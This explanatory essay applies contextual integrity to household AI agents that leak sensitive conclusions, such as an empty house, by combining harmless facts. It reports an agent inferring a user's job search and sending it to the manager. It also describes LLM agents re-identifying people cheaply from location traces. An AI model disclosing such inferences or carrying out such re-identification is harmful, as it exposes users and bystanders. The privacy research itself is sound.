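# Teaching AI agents what to share when harm comes from inference

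## Contextual integrity and assistants that hold household data

Assistants built on large language models now keep family calendars, answer messages, order groceries and control the heating. For this they hold many small facts about the household, and they pass some of them on. In one invented household, the assistant holds three such facts: the thermostat has been in economy mode since Friday, the grocery delivery is paused until the 19th, and the dog is booked into a kennel.

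Each of these facts is an ordinary thing to tell someone. A heating engineer may want the thermostat setting before a service visit. The grocer and the neighbour who shares the order have to know about the pause. The vet may need to send the kennel a vaccination record. Each fact also has an everyday explanation on its own. People turn the heating down to save money, skip a delivery because the freezer is full, and board a dog while the builders are in. But a stranger who has all three facts will probably conclude that the house is empty and likely to stay empty until the 19th.

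A burglary that followed would be an inference harm, because the damage comes from a conclusion that someone draws from disclosed facts, none of which states it. The inference is compositional, meaning that the facts support it together but none supports it alone. Intelligence analysts call this the mosaic effect, in which a reader pieces together classified information from unclassified items. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to AI agents, where the agent itself may piece the facts together.

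### What a household agent reads and sends

An agent here is a language model that reads a user's data and acts for the user through tools such as email, calendar and device controls. The model uses a tool by writing a request, known as a tool call, that contains the necessary details, such as a recipient, a date and a few lines of text. The result is added to what the model reads next.

Such agents are already consumer products. In September 2026, *The new CC, an AI agent built for families* (Shane, 2026) announced that Google was opening CC to groups, beginning with households. Until then, CC had been an experimental assistant for one person. *This Google AI experiment wants to become your family’s unpaid intern* (Oberoi, 2026) explains that CC has its own Google account, and that up to six people share things such as school emails, calendar invitations, PDFs and receipts with it much as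 they would with a friend. It compiles a daily brief, adds events to a family calendar, fills in permission slips and remembers details such as favourite restaurants. It does not submit forms or payments on its own, so a person can check those before they go out, but it writes calendar entries itself. Google Labs' *CC*, the notice for the one-person version, told users that the agent "accesses, processes, and connects data" from their email, calendar and files. Connecting data is a large part of what makes the service useful, and the mosaic effect also requires it.

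Amazon's Alexa+ is even closer to the invented household. Amazon says it can adjust the thermostat, fill a grocery cart, update the family calendar, recall when the dog was last vaccinated, show the security cameras while the owners are away, and unlock the door. Amazon also says it has tens of millions of customers. Fortune (2025) describes a home where the assistant even keeps track of which of each family member's restaurant suggestions were vetoed.

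When the model runs on a company's servers, that company is the first to receive the household's data. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* that cloud-based home assistants typically send the user's profile and the current state of the devices along with each command. The agent can also disclose data to others through a message to a neighbour, a registration form, a calendar entry that invitees can see, or a tool call, which often has a free-text field where the agent can write anything it has read. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, points out that an agent can call the right tools and finish the job while still sending private facts where they aren't needed. Even a web search discloses something, since an agent that looks up kennels with space until the 19th gives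 the search company that date.

### Contextual integrity

Most researchers on agents define privacy using contextual integrity, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, has been developing since 2004. Its basic unit is the information flow, in which a sender passes information about a subject to a recipient. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) holds that an action preserves privacy when the flows it produces conform to the legitimate norms of their social context, and violates privacy when they don't. Contexts are domains of life such as health care, education or the family, each with its own roles, activities and purposes. Some norms are laws, while others are unwritten, such as the norm against asking colleagues what they earn.

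A fully stated flow norm has five parameters, shown here for one flow, the household's message booking the dog into the kennel.

| Parameter | What it specifies | The kennel booking |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who passes the information on, and in what role | The dog's owner, as a customer, with the agent writing the message |
| Recipient | Who receives it, and in what role | The kennel, as the business looking after the dog |
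| Subject | Whom the information is about | The owner and, less obviously, everyone else who lives in the house |
| Information type | What kind of information it is | The dates of the dog's stay |
| Transmission principle | The condition under which it passes | In confidence, for the purpose of the booking |

Changing one parameter can change whether a flow is appropriate. If the kennel puts its bookings on a public web page, the subject and the dates stay the same, but the flow has a new sender and new recipients and is no longer confidential. Nissenbaum therefore insists on specifying all five parameters. In two large survey experiments by Martin and Nissenbaum, people interpreted descriptions of information practices differently when the descriptions left parameters out.

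The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five. Examples include consent, confidentiality, legal compulsion, sale and reciprocity. Nissenbaum's illustration of reciprocity applies well to a home with a doorbell camera. People on a pavement can see who is looking at them, but they can't see who is watching through a camera. The camera therefore changes a condition of the flow, even though anyone on the pavement could already see the passer-by.

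Nissenbaum holds that an appropriate flow of information doesn't reduce privacy at all. The simplest rival view equates privacy with secrecy, so that every disclosure is a loss, and telling the kennel the dates is justified only if the convenience of a holiday outweighs it. An agent that minimised disclosure for its own sake would do best by never booking the kennel. A list of sensitive topics isn't enough to guide the agent either. Mireshghallah, in *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, recalls an OpenAI demonstration in which ChatGPT wrote a Secret Santa email that listed everybody's gift for everybody to read and asked them all to keep the gifts a surprise. Gift ideas are about as harmless as personal information gets, but the email sent them to the wrong people.

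Another rival view, which dominates websites and apps, equates privacy with consent. If a company notifies people of a practice and they agree to it, the practice is acceptable whatever it involves. Nissenbaum treats consent as one transmission principle among many. A norm may require the subject's consent, a parent's consent instead, or none at all. Consent is also a poor defence against the mosaic effect. The householder could sincerely agree to each of the three disclosures, on three different days, without being asked about what they reveal together. Nissenbaum does allow that an app for friends might reasonably require the subject's consent for all sharing. That rule fits a household agent less well, because the agent also writes to grocers, schools and strangers outside the family.

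Contextual integrity favors existing norms by default, but Nissenbaum would still have evaluators test them against the interests of the people affected, broader ethical and political values, and the purposes of the context itself. Medical confidentiality passes the last test because patients who fear exposure lie to their doctors or stay away, which keeps doctors from treating them properly.

### Three routes to harm

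A stranger can learn from an agent's answers that a house is empty, even if the agent never made that inference itself. Suppose a family is selling a pushchair online and leaves the agent to deal with the buyer. The buyer is bringing a toddler and asks whether there is a dog, and the agent replies that the dog is in kennels. The buyer asks whether the pushchair could wait in the hall or whether it is damp there, and the agent says it may be a little cold, since the heating is on low. The buyer then asks whether a van in the drive would block any deliveries, and the agent says no, because no groceries are due before the 19th. All three answers are true and relevant to the questions, but the buyer can infer from them that the family is away. An agent that checked its replies only for sensitive statements would find none.

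A recipient can also combine what the agent shares with information from other sources. Nissenbaum retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison in which a priest at a party mentions that the first person ever to confess to him admitted to a murder. Later a man greets the priest warmly and says that he was the first to confess to him. A guest who heard both remarks now knows who the murderer is, although neither speaker disclosed it. The priest's remark gave the guest background knowledge, which is information that a recipient already has or can look up and can combine with a new disclosure. An agent that wants to prevent this sort of harm therefore has to estimate other people's background knowledge. The observer may also be someone other than the person the agent is writing to. *MosaicLeaks* (2026), a study of research agents that search the web while working on private documents,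 considers an adversary who watches the agent's queries and reconstructs sensitive facts from searches that look innocuous individually.

An agent can also draw the conclusion itself and state it. When asked about collection times, it might combine the thermostat, grocery and kennel records and reply that the family is away until the 19th. Qiao and colleagues give the example of an expense report. The agent preparing it finds a restaurant charge in the user's bank statement, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card that identifies the guest as a recruiter for a competitor, and a search about whether non-compete clauses are valid. It infers that the user may be looking for another job and includes this in the report, which goes to the user's manager. Nobody attacked the system, and every tool worked as intended. Qiao and colleagues suggest that one plausible cause is training that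 rewards complete and helpful answers, since joining the fragments makes an answer fuller. Because the agent states the sensitive conclusion, someone checking the outgoing text could find it.

An agent can also store a conclusion or act on it without telling anyone. It might save "family away until the 19th" to its memory, or add it to a calendar that the cleaner can read. It might switch off the porch light while the family is away, which a passer-by can see. Assistants normally store information of this general kind. HomeLLaMA, the home assistant that Huang and colleagues built, condenses each conversation into a short profile of topics, preferences, the command and the plan that the user approved, though it keeps the profile on a device in the home. If an agent stores a conclusion without the facts behind it, it may later treat the conclusion as an ordinary household fact that it can share.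 Qiao and colleagues do not measure memory or downstream spread.

This last route also strains the theory. The five parameters describe flows, and a conclusion that sits in an agent's memory has not yet flowed to any other person. Anupam Datta, who has worked with Nissenbaum on formal versions of contextual integrity, has urged a further parameter for the use of information, and Nissenbaum is "increasingly persuaded" that the theory may need one. (Which norm should govern an inferred fact at all is a harder question, and one that Nissenbaum counts among the theory's own challenges.)

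Leakage of memorised training data, in which a model repeats personal details from its training text, is a different problem. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) classifies it separately from both inference and leaks of the material an agent is working with.

### Why a household is a hard case

Most assistants are designed on the assumption that there is one user. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of what happens when that assumption fails. The assumption is built into the standard conversation format for language models, which has a single role for human input. Unless the designers add something, a mother, a lodger and a seven-year-old all reach the model as "the user". Chen and colleagues distinguish a principal, whose instructions and interests the assistant is meant to serve, from a non-user, who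 never operates it but appears in its data or within range of its sensors. When others become involved, one person's stored data can reach another user, the assistant can make sensitive inferences about people who never chose to use it, and it can mistake a bystander's remark for its owner's instruction.

Household data can concern people other than the person who shares it. The three facts about the empty house concern everyone who lives there, though probably one person made the arrangements. When a parent forwards emails from school, the emails are about the child, but the parent decides to share them. Calendar entries for a carer's visits reveal the carer's working hours and also that somebody in the house needs care. The carer and the person receiving care may want the same entry handled differently. Guests leave a record too. *Simulating the Resident* (2026) notes that lights, thermostats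 and speakers produce continuous traces of how people live and move about a home.

An agent therefore has to keep track of whom it is acting for and whom each fact is about. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes both in its test of workplace agents. For every protected fact, it records the subject and the people who must not receive it, and it separately marks the person the agent works for. Job titles settle much of this in an office, but at home one woman may be a mother, a patient and the cleaner's employer in the same afternoon, and different norms apply to each role.

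An assistant has more to check when it writes to a group chat. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) treats a message to a group as acceptable only if every pairing of a private fact with a recipient is appropriate, and counts a single bad pairing as a leak. With ten private facts and six people in the family chat, the assistant has sixty pairings to get right.

Nissenbaum concedes that critics may be right to suspect that established norms reflect what powerful people prefer, and this suspicion is plausible in the home. *AI For Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025), an interview study, reports that the system's administrator or the most technically able resident tends to control the privacy settings, which puts children and older adults at a disadvantage. *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025) proposes giving each household agent a separate memory and having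 it ask the family member concerned, including teenagers, before it passes anything to another agent. This gives teenagers some say, but it doesn't help a plumber listed in the calendar or a school friend recorded by the doorbell camera, because they have no account through which the agent could ask them.

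## Which norm applies to an inferred fact

Each of the three facts about the empty house has a fairly clear norm, because particular outsiders have an ordinary reason to know it. An agent that combines them also learns a fourth fact, that the family is away until the 19th. Nobody in the family told the agent this or gave it permission to share it. Before the agent can check a message containing this fact against a norm, it has to know whether the norm comes from the three original facts, from the subject of the inferred fact, or from somewhere else.

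### The data food chain

Nissenbaum explains the problem by comparing data to a food chain. Data derived from other data is of a higher order than its source. A shopping list, for example, is of a higher order than the mouse clicks that produced it, but of a lower order than a guess about the shopper's health. The derivation may rest on deduction, a statistical pattern or common knowledge.

Nissenbaum's best-known example is the American retailer Target, whose analysts used purchase records to identify pregnant customers. She thinks the case shocked people partly because the purchases seemed unrelated to pregnancy, and partly because an ordinary department store could uncover something so intimate. A similar practice existed in the 1980s, when officials could find people committing welfare fraud by matching a list of welfare recipients against a list of federal employees. Congress was worried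 enough to pass a law on computer matching in 1988.

Some conclusions don't even have an ordinary name. Data brokers, companies that trade in personal data, have a category called "rural everlasting" for older, less educated people of low net worth who live in the countryside. Heart disease, by contrast, is a concept doctors already had, and they can look for the disease by other means. Nissenbaum still doesn't draw a sharp line between the two, because both labels single people out for different treatment, such as a higher insurance premium or fewer discounts. A household agent could easily create its own category, such as "quiet week", that no existing norm mentions.

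### Whether norms travel up or down

The prevailing view in industry is that an inferred fact falls under the same norms as the data it was inferred from. Nissenbaum traces this view to a few premises: a company is entitled to its customers' data because they accepted a privacy policy; data is property that the company may buy, sell and pool; and merely reasoning from legitimately held data does not compromise anyone's privacy. Defenders of the view appeal to free speech and the right to think. Under this view, an insurer that buys a fitness company could handle predictions about a customer's heart under the same loose terms that covered the customer's step count. Similarly, the household's agent could share the inference "away until the 19th" as freely as the thermostat setting.

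A neighbour who sees the dog leave and notices that no groceries have come does nothing wrong by concluding that the family is away, and a rule against drawing such conclusions would be absurd. But that doesn't make it acceptable to post the conclusion on the street's message board.

The common-sense view is the reverse, that the norms for an inferred fact should also cover the data that reveals it. If pregnancy is private, and buying vitamins and toiletries reveals it, then the norms for pregnancy should cover those purchases. Nissenbaum expects defenders of current practice to find this perverse, but she has precedents. Americans came to support limits on sharing Social Security numbers once they saw how much identity fraud depended on them. After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, many people demanded similar limits for telephone metadata, the records of who called whom and when, which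 law enforcement had considered itself free to use.

If this were a general rule, though, a household agent could share almost nothing, because nearly every fact about a home helps reveal something sensitive to a recipient who has enough other facts. If the agent had to apply to the kennel dates the strictest norm for any conclusion they could support, it couldn't book the kennel.

Nissenbaum argues that the norms for a piece of data don't automatically apply to the facts inferred from it, or the reverse. She draws an analogy with fertiliser bombs. The fertiliser in the Oklahoma City bomb was roughly what a farmer would need for a 12.5-acre cornfield, so buying it would not have raised suspicion. Yet nobody would defend building a bomb on the ground that each ingredient is harmless. The bomb's moral standing depends on things like its purpose and effects, and the standing of its ingredients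 doesn't settle it. In the same way, people should judge the flow of a conclusion on its own merits, whatever reasoning produced it, so the soundness of Target's statistics doesn't justify using them.

The second half of the example seems to point the other way. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security proposed that anyone buying more than a set amount of ammonium nitrate fertiliser should have to register, which would have extended a restriction from the bomb to its ingredient. Nissenbaum writes that privacy expectations may as plausibly travel down the chain as up. The two positions are compatible if the ingredient is restricted because of an evaluation, and not automatically because the bomb is. The department was addressing a particular danger, and its proposal still let farmers buy fertiliser. An agent following this approach would keep giving the kennel its dates. It might tell the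 aunt who waters the plants that the family is away, but refuse to tell the stranger who is buying the pushchair. If that stranger already knew about the dog and the heating, the agent might also withhold the grocery date from them, although it would still give that date to the grocer.

Nissenbaum's rule seems right, but it is also the hardest to apply because it requires the agent to use judgement. An agent could apply the industry rule by copying labels from inputs to outputs, and the common-sense rule by using a list of sensitive conclusions and the facts that lead to them.

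### What an agent would need to know

For a familiar practice, an evaluator starts by comparing the new flow with the established norm. Nissenbaum admits that newly derived data may have no established norm. The evaluator can then describe the flow by its five parameters and go straight to the three tests of interests, values and contextual purposes. She applies all three to targeted advertising. Profiling serves the advertising networks and arguably harms the people profiled. Researchers have found that it discriminates by gender and race. There is also growing evidence that it makes consumers trust online shops less, which harms the marketplace itself.

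Before telling the neighbour that the family is away, an agent weighing the harms and benefits would need to know how discreet the neighbour is, who else will hear, and whether the house is empty. If the eldest daughter has stayed behind to revise for exams, the message is false, and correcting it would disclose that she is alone.

Applying values such as fairness requires knowing who has power over whom. For example, an agent might infer that a cleaner is ill from three cancelled visits and a pharmacy's number in the call log. The inference may well be correct, but the agent would be sharing it with the cleaner's employer, who can act on it before the cleaner has said anything.

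The purposes of a context are harder still, because people disagree about them. Nissenbaum points out that even in health care, where the aims are comparatively clear, people argue over whether prevention matters more than cure. Purposes can also count against the person the information is about, as when public health officials need to hear about an infectious patient. Similarly, if an elderly father has asked for privacy but his kettle and bathroom light have been off since yesterday, the purposes of family life probably favour telling his daughter.

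An agent probably lacks local knowledge more than general knowledge, since language models have read a great deal about neighbours, employers and fathers. It may not know whether the aunt and the neighbour are on speaking terms, or what the father meant when he asked for privacy. It can ask about some of this, but asking interrupts people. When it can't find out, Nissenbaum's closing principles suggest a default. She puts the burden of proof on those who process data to show that the results do no harm and meet people's expectations, so an agent that can't justify sharing a conclusion should withhold it.

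### Data primitives

Nissenbaum uses the term "data primitives" for what is at the bottom of the chain, such as the electrical pulse from a mouse click, the signal from a motion detector or a pair of GPS coordinates. She compares them to a mark in wet sand. A walker sees first an impression, then a footprint, then probably a man's footprint. A tracker might notice a limp, and someone who has heard the news might recognise an escaped prisoner. A mouse click acquires meaning in similar steps, until it is an order for shoes or a search for syphilis on a medical website. People have norms about the search but not about the electrical pulse from which it was inferred.

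This is a serious difficulty for a theory that relies on norms, and engineers run into it. A manufacturer of lighting and temperature controls for large buildings insisted to researchers that it couldn't design privacy into the product, because the product only recorded temperature, light and motion. Someone can use those readings to work out where people are and how many are in a room, and with a list of office numbers, perhaps who they are. Nissenbaum also describes a project that used phone data, including movement readings and how fast people respond to texts, to predict a personality disorder called impulsivity. Engineers designing a sensor may have no way of knowing what others will later infer from its data.

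Rival theories eventually face the same difficulty. Someone who equates privacy with secrecy or control can protect a pulse reading without asking what it means. But nobody defends secrecy or control over all data, and explaining why some data deserves protection requires explaining what it reveals. Asking for consent doesn't help much either, because people have clear views on whether an app should know that they are in a hospital, but much vaguer ones on whether it should know their latitude and longitude, even though the coordinates are more precise.

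A language model can supply the missing meaning. Given a log with motion in the hall at 2.10, 2.45 and 3.20 and the kettle on at 3.25, it can write that somebody in the house is sleeping badly. Norms apply to that description, so the agent can now recognise that sending the raw log to the heating company would disclose a fact about someone's health. Leaving the log uninterpreted would not protect anyone, because the heating company can use a language model too.

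But the sentence about bad sleep is itself a new piece of higher-order data. No such statement existed in the house until the model wrote it. It is short, easy to search for and easy to forward, and it may be wrong, since somebody may have been up watching the cricket. Whether it helps or harms the family depends largely on what the agent does with it. If the agent uses it to check one outgoing message and then deletes it, the family has gained some protection and lost little. If the agent stores it in a profile, it has done to the family what Target did to its customers. In other cases, there is no such sentence for a person or an agent to compare with a norm, because machine learning, as Nissenbaum notes, can sort people for different treatment without forming any concept of what they have in common.

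### Information flow as causal flow

Labels such as "dates of the dog's stay" describe what a message is about, but what someone can infer from the message depends on what it is connected to. Benthall (2018), in *Context, Causality, and Information Flow*, a dissertation supervised in part by Nissenbaum, rejects the idea that data contains its own meaning. He defines an information flow as a causal flow in the context of other causal relations. Events in a causal system have regular, law-like correspondences with other events, which he calls nomic associations. These associations allow a person who learns of one event to infer another.

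The message to the kennel mentions only a dog, but it carries information about the holiday because the holiday causes the booking and the booking causes the message. If the dog went to the same kennel every weekday, the same words would carry almost no information about a holiday. If the recipient knows that builders are in the house, the building work could also explain the booking, and a holiday becomes less likely. The five parameters could have the same values in all of these cases. The cases differ in the surrounding causes and in what the recipient knows about them, and Benthall's definition takes both into account.

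The definition also supports norms based on where information came from. Benthall observes that privacy policies sometimes restrict information by topic and sometimes by origin. Origin is more reliable when people can infer one topic from another, because a conclusion drawn from the medical folder still comes from that folder, whatever it is about. A family could decide that nothing derived from the folder goes to the school without a parent's approval. The agent would then not have to settle whether "will miss swimming until March" is medical information. Nissenbaum, who worked on the idea with Benthall, describes origin as a supplement to her theory for a world in which information types no longer give enough protection.

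Causal flow includes actions as well as words. One of Benthall's models describes a system that is safe as long as nobody observes certain actuators, the parts through which it acts on the world. When an agent turns off the porch light for the holiday, the light is an actuator that the whole street can see.

The account doesn't determine which flows are appropriate, and turning it directly into a prohibition would be much too strict. In computer science, noninterference is, roughly, a guarantee that nothing an outsider can see depends on the secret. A household that demanded this for its holiday could not book the kennel, because it makes the booking only when it is going away. Somebody also has to draw up the causal model. That is feasible for software, but a family's life has far more causes, and the agent can't see many of them.

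### Whether a private inference is a flow

An agent might infer from a family's records that the family is away. On a plain reading of Nissenbaum's theory, this inference is not an information flow, because the records belong to the family, the agent works for the family, and it has told nobody what it inferred.

Information theory gives this reading some support. Let H be whether the family is on holiday, R the household's records and C the conclusion that the agent computes from those records alone. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, states that I(H; C) ≤ I(H; R), where I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Processing the records therefore can't add information about the holiday. The reading also has practical support, because an agent that must never infer that the house is empty can't notice when its next message would let a stranger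 infer it.

Qiao and colleagues are warier, because a sensitive conclusion that an agent leaves out of its answer may still persist in logs and in the text that the model carries forward, where other parts of the system can use it. They call this latent leakage and treat it as a residual danger for future study, but they score agents on what their final answers disclose. In 440 of 4,000 outputs from four models that write out their reasoning, the sensitive conclusion appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. An engineer or another program with access to that reasoning could read it.

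The theorem is also less helpful than it looks, because it concerns what an ideal reasoner could extract, and real organisations are not ideal reasoners. Target held the receipts, but nobody there knew from them who was pregnant until its analysts did their work. Nissenbaum considers a case in which the norms let Facebook learn a user's sexual orientation only if the user posts it. If Facebook infers it from the user's friendships instead, she holds that the prohibition still applies, although nobody sent Facebook the fact. So under her theory, an inference can count as a way for information to reach a recipient, provided that whoever makes the inference is a separate party.

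Whether an agent's inference gives a fact to a second party depends largely on whose agent it is. If the agent runs on a device in the home and discards the conclusion after use, it is hard to identify a second party who has received the fact. If it runs on a company's servers and the company keeps logs, the company has received a fact about the family. A household also contains several parties. Suppose the agent is doing a father's budget and infers from his daughter's pharmacy orders that she is pregnant. The agent works for both of them, and the theory gives no clear answer on whether the fact has passed from her to someone else.

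In a survey included in the dissertation, Benthall, Seda Gürses and Nissenbaum concede that contextual integrity doesn't recognise the threat that can come from merely holding data, and they consider adding a concept of exposure to cover it. "Exposure" describes a conclusion stored in an agent's memory better than "flow" or "leakage" does.

### Objections to contextual integrity

All of this assumes that contextual integrity is the right theory to repair, which some critics doubt. An old complaint is that the theory protects the powerful by favoring existing norms. Nissenbaum replies that her method of evaluation is as likely as any other to expose a tyrannical convention, but this holds only if someone carries out the evaluation. The complaint is weaker for inferred facts because there is often no existing norm to favor, but the theory then gives less guidance too.

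In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), the legal scholar Diamantis makes a version of the complaint that is harder to answer. He predicts that privacy would shrink if judges adopted the theory as a rule of law. He argues that people notice and resist an abrupt change in how their information flows, but if a company moves in small steps, nobody sues, expectations adjust, and each new practice becomes the standard for judging the next. Judges' mistakes would make this worse. If a court wrongly blocks a practice, the company can change a detail and try again, but if it wrongly allows one, people get used to it, which then counts in the practice's favour. This is a forecast, and Diamantis doesn't have a series of decided cases to support it. But the same process could happen outside court. For example, a family whose agent reports every morning on where everyone was the day before may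 stop finding this strange within a few months.

In her earlier book, Nissenbaum answered the worry about slow erosion by hoping that social contexts are robust enough to stop it. That defence is weak when the context is a home and a single company designs the agent.

Diamantis also argues that the theory is too vague to decide disputes. Its proponents compare a search engine to a public library, which keeps its readers' borrowing records confidential. But when he took his son to get a library card, he had to hand over his driving licence, so by the same analogy Google could demand identification before every search. Google would prefer to describe its users as customers, and the theory gives no way to choose between that description and the library analogy. It also doesn't rank the values used in its evaluation, so a judge who must weigh freedom, security, efficiency and democracy can reach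 almost any result. The same dispute could arise over a household agent. It could be compared to a housekeeper, who naturally knows when the family is away, or to a shop assistant working for a retailer, who should not know.

The best reply is Nissenbaum's argument that her theory does no worse here than any other that relies on social norms. Diamantis allows that the theory may be the best available and may erode privacy more slowly than its rivals. He suggests repairing it by describing the context from one party's point of view, ranking the values, and forbidding some practices outright, even if people have come to accept them, though he doubts that the result would still be contextual integrity. Someone building an agent need not worry much about that, because a rule such as "Never tell a stranger that the house is empty" is good whether or not it is faithful to the theory.

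The remaining objection concerns how researchers use the theory. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, examined nine works that apply it to chatbots and agents. Seven described flows with all five parameters, but all nine replaced norms with a stand-in, usually legal rules or survey respondents' preferences. None carried out or mentioned the ethical evaluation. The stand-ins can mislead. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. Patients may dislike the rule that doctors must report certain diseases, even though it serves public health.

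Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept that leaving out the evaluation doesn't make the nine works obsolete, and in some cases they would be content if researchers claimed less. Nissenbaum is more permissive and allows that a person may accept some of her theses without the rest. That seems reasonable for ordinary disclosures, because a survey about whether a doctor may email a school will usually detect an existing norm. Leaving out the evaluation is harder to justify for inferred facts. If there is no settled norm for a pregnancy that a shop has deduced from vitamin purchases, Nissenbaum's answer rests entirely on the evaluation that all nine works omitted.

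## What location data and household routines reveal

Weighing the harm of an inferred fact requires knowing which facts people can infer, and intuition is a poor guide to that. A week of somebody's movements reveals more about their income than about their age. A request for a hotel fridge can reveal an illness. Researchers have tested inferences like these on location traces, electricity meters, home sensors, network traffic and ordinary writing, and most of the newer studies use a language model to make the inferences.

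### Location

A location trace is a list of the places and times that a phone or car has recorded. Someone who obtains a trace with no name on it may want to distinguish it from everyone else's or find out whose it is.

Picking out one person's trace in location data has been easy for years. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) recounts the main results. In 2013 de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points, each a place and a time, single out 95% of the people in a dataset of 1.5 million phone users. In 2021 Farzanehfar and colleagues found nearly the same, up to 93%, in country-scale data. These results matter most when somebody already knows the four points. A colleague who remembers two lunches and two meetings could find the right trace and then see where the person went the rest of the time, including in the evenings.

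Identifying the person behind a location trace used to be much harder. In 2007 Krumm took two weeks of GPS records from 172 drivers, estimated where each driver lived, and looked up the addresses in a free online directory. This named only about 5% of the drivers, mainly because the tools were crude. Only 1.2% of the location readings matched the driver's true home address, and the directory had no entry for 43% of the addresses the drivers reported.

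Thees and colleagues gave the same job to language-model agents. They recruited 43 people in Switzerland who agreed to the attempt, without checking beforehand how visible these people were online. The agents received three weeks of coordinates for each person and worked without human help. They estimated where the phone was at night and during the working day, searched public sources for who lived and worked there, and stopped if the evidence was too weak. The agents correctly named 18 of the 43 people, which was 72% of the 25 the researchers had found to be identifiable by searching by hand. An attempt cost $2.24 on average and took 17 minutes, and all 43 were finished within a day.

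The agents were fairly careful. They put forward 19 names, and one was wrong. In two other cases they found the right household but could not tell its members apart, which still reveals a surname. In two more they found the right name but rejected it for lack of evidence. A less scrupulous user could lower the standard of evidence and accept more names, including some wrong ones.

Thees and colleagues generated artificial traces around each participant's true home and work addresses, with realistic jitter and gaps, and added invented leisure stops as a distraction. The study therefore shows that agents can often identify a person by name from two true addresses. It is weaker evidence about real traces, in which noisier readings might hide the addresses, but genuine habits, such as a weekly evening at a club that publishes its membership, might reveal who the person is. The sample is also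 small and Swiss, and the agents could consult a national register of buildings. Thees and colleagues compare their 72% with Krumm's 5%, but Krumm's figure counts every driver, findable or not, so 42% is the fairer comparison. They did not time a human analyst, so nobody knows exactly how much labour the $2.24 replaces. At present the company that hosts the model can notice and refuse such requests, but Thees and colleagues expect that openly available models running on ordinary hardware will remove this check.

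Most recipients of a household agent's messages, such as a kennel taking a booking, already know the family's name. They might also learn what kind of people the family are, though movement is better evidence of some traits than of others. In *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?*, Wang, Carroll and colleagues (2026) used a week of phone locations for 5,000 residents of Shenzhen and records of their age, gender, occupation and income. They reduced each person's movements to 18 numbers, such as how far the person ranged and how often they returned to the same places, and trained classifiers to predict the four attributes from those numbers.

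They scored the guesses by AUC, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random person who has the attribute above a random person who lacks it. Blind guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.708 for above-median income, 0.559 for being male, 0.555 for being 40 or older, and 0.545 for having a white-collar job. The last three are better than chance across thousands of people but nearly useless for judging any one of them. A richer description of the same movements might do better. *HiCoTraj* (2025) turns coordinates into a written chronicle of a person's week, from which a language model infers demographic traits.

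Past movement helps predict future movement. Wang and colleagues asked a language model to pick a person's next stop from 100 candidates. The model was right 5.6% of the time with no earlier days of data and 18.5% of the time with six days. Adding the person's age, gender, occupation and income made no detectable difference. A simple rule that favoured places the person had visited often and recently was right 33% of the time. When the next stop was somewhere new, the model did worse than chance. People are predictable when they repeat themselves, and even a simple method can exploit this. An agent that shows a stranger someone's calendar for the past two weeks is therefore probably also revealing much of what that person will do next week.

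The same experiment shows that accuracy figures can depend heavily on how the wrong candidates are chosen. When Wang and colleagues drew the 99 wrong candidates from nearby places, the model scored 21.7% on a sample of 300 people. It scored 64.3% on the same people and histories when the wrong candidates came from popular places across the city.

Regular habits add a further risk when a company trains a model on movement data. In *Secrets Everywhere*, Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) audited several such models on three public datasets. In some settings, up to 85% of the training traces showed strong signs of memorisation, and the models memorised the traces of people with fixed routines more than those of other people. Traces that a model had memorised more strongly took fewer attempts to reconstruct. A parent who does the same school run every day and visits the same clinic every Tuesday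 is therefore more exposed than someone whose movements vary.

### Meters, sensors and network traffic

A home usually draws more electricity when people are in it. *How good is good enough?* (2015) explains that this appeals to engineers who want to run heating and lights efficiently because utilities are already installing smart meters outside homes, so software can estimate occupancy without motion sensors in the rooms. The correlation is imperfect, since a sleeping family uses little power and an empty house with a dehumidifier running uses a lot.

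Accuracy figures for detecting occupancy from electricity use do not always come from homes. *Avoiding Occupancy Detection from Smart Meter using Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) cites an earlier study that reached around 94% accuracy by metering the devices on employees' desks in a research centre. A desk generally has one user, whose devices use less power when they leave. A house often has several occupants, and its fridge and timed boiler run even when everyone is out, so designers should not assume that the 94% figure applies to homes.

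Electricity records can also single out a household, much as four points on a map single out a phone. *Unique in the Smart Grid* (2022) found a large set of real consumption records to be highly distinctive. Deleting customers' names before publishing such records therefore gives limited protection, because someone who knows a few of a household's readings may be able to find the rest.

Motion and door sensors can reveal more specific activities, such as cooking or showering. Language models are good at recognising these activities because they can apply common-sense knowledge, but *Thou Shalt Not Prompt* (2025) raises concerns about the privacy and reliability of using them and offers a method that doesn't require prompting. Software writes a short summary of the sensor readings and converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for a description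 of each activity, then picks the activity whose embedding is closest to the summary's. The method needs no labelled examples, so a company could apply it to a home it has never studied.

An agent's own network traffic can also reveal information about its user. Encryption hides the content of messages but not patterns such as their timing and volume. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports that an eavesdropper can use these patterns to recognise which AI agents a person uses, and then estimate which of 12 broad occupational groups the person belongs to. Accuracy improved for both simulated users and the 49 real users tested as more agents appeared in their history. A household agent cannot prevent this by wording its messages carefully, since the eavesdropper never reads them.

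None of these sensor and traffic studies measures how accurately illness, religion or the state of a marriage can be inferred from a home's devices. A log of when the kettle and bathroom lights are used may well contain clues to all three, but a designer who wants error rates will find better evidence in studies of inference from text.

### Writing

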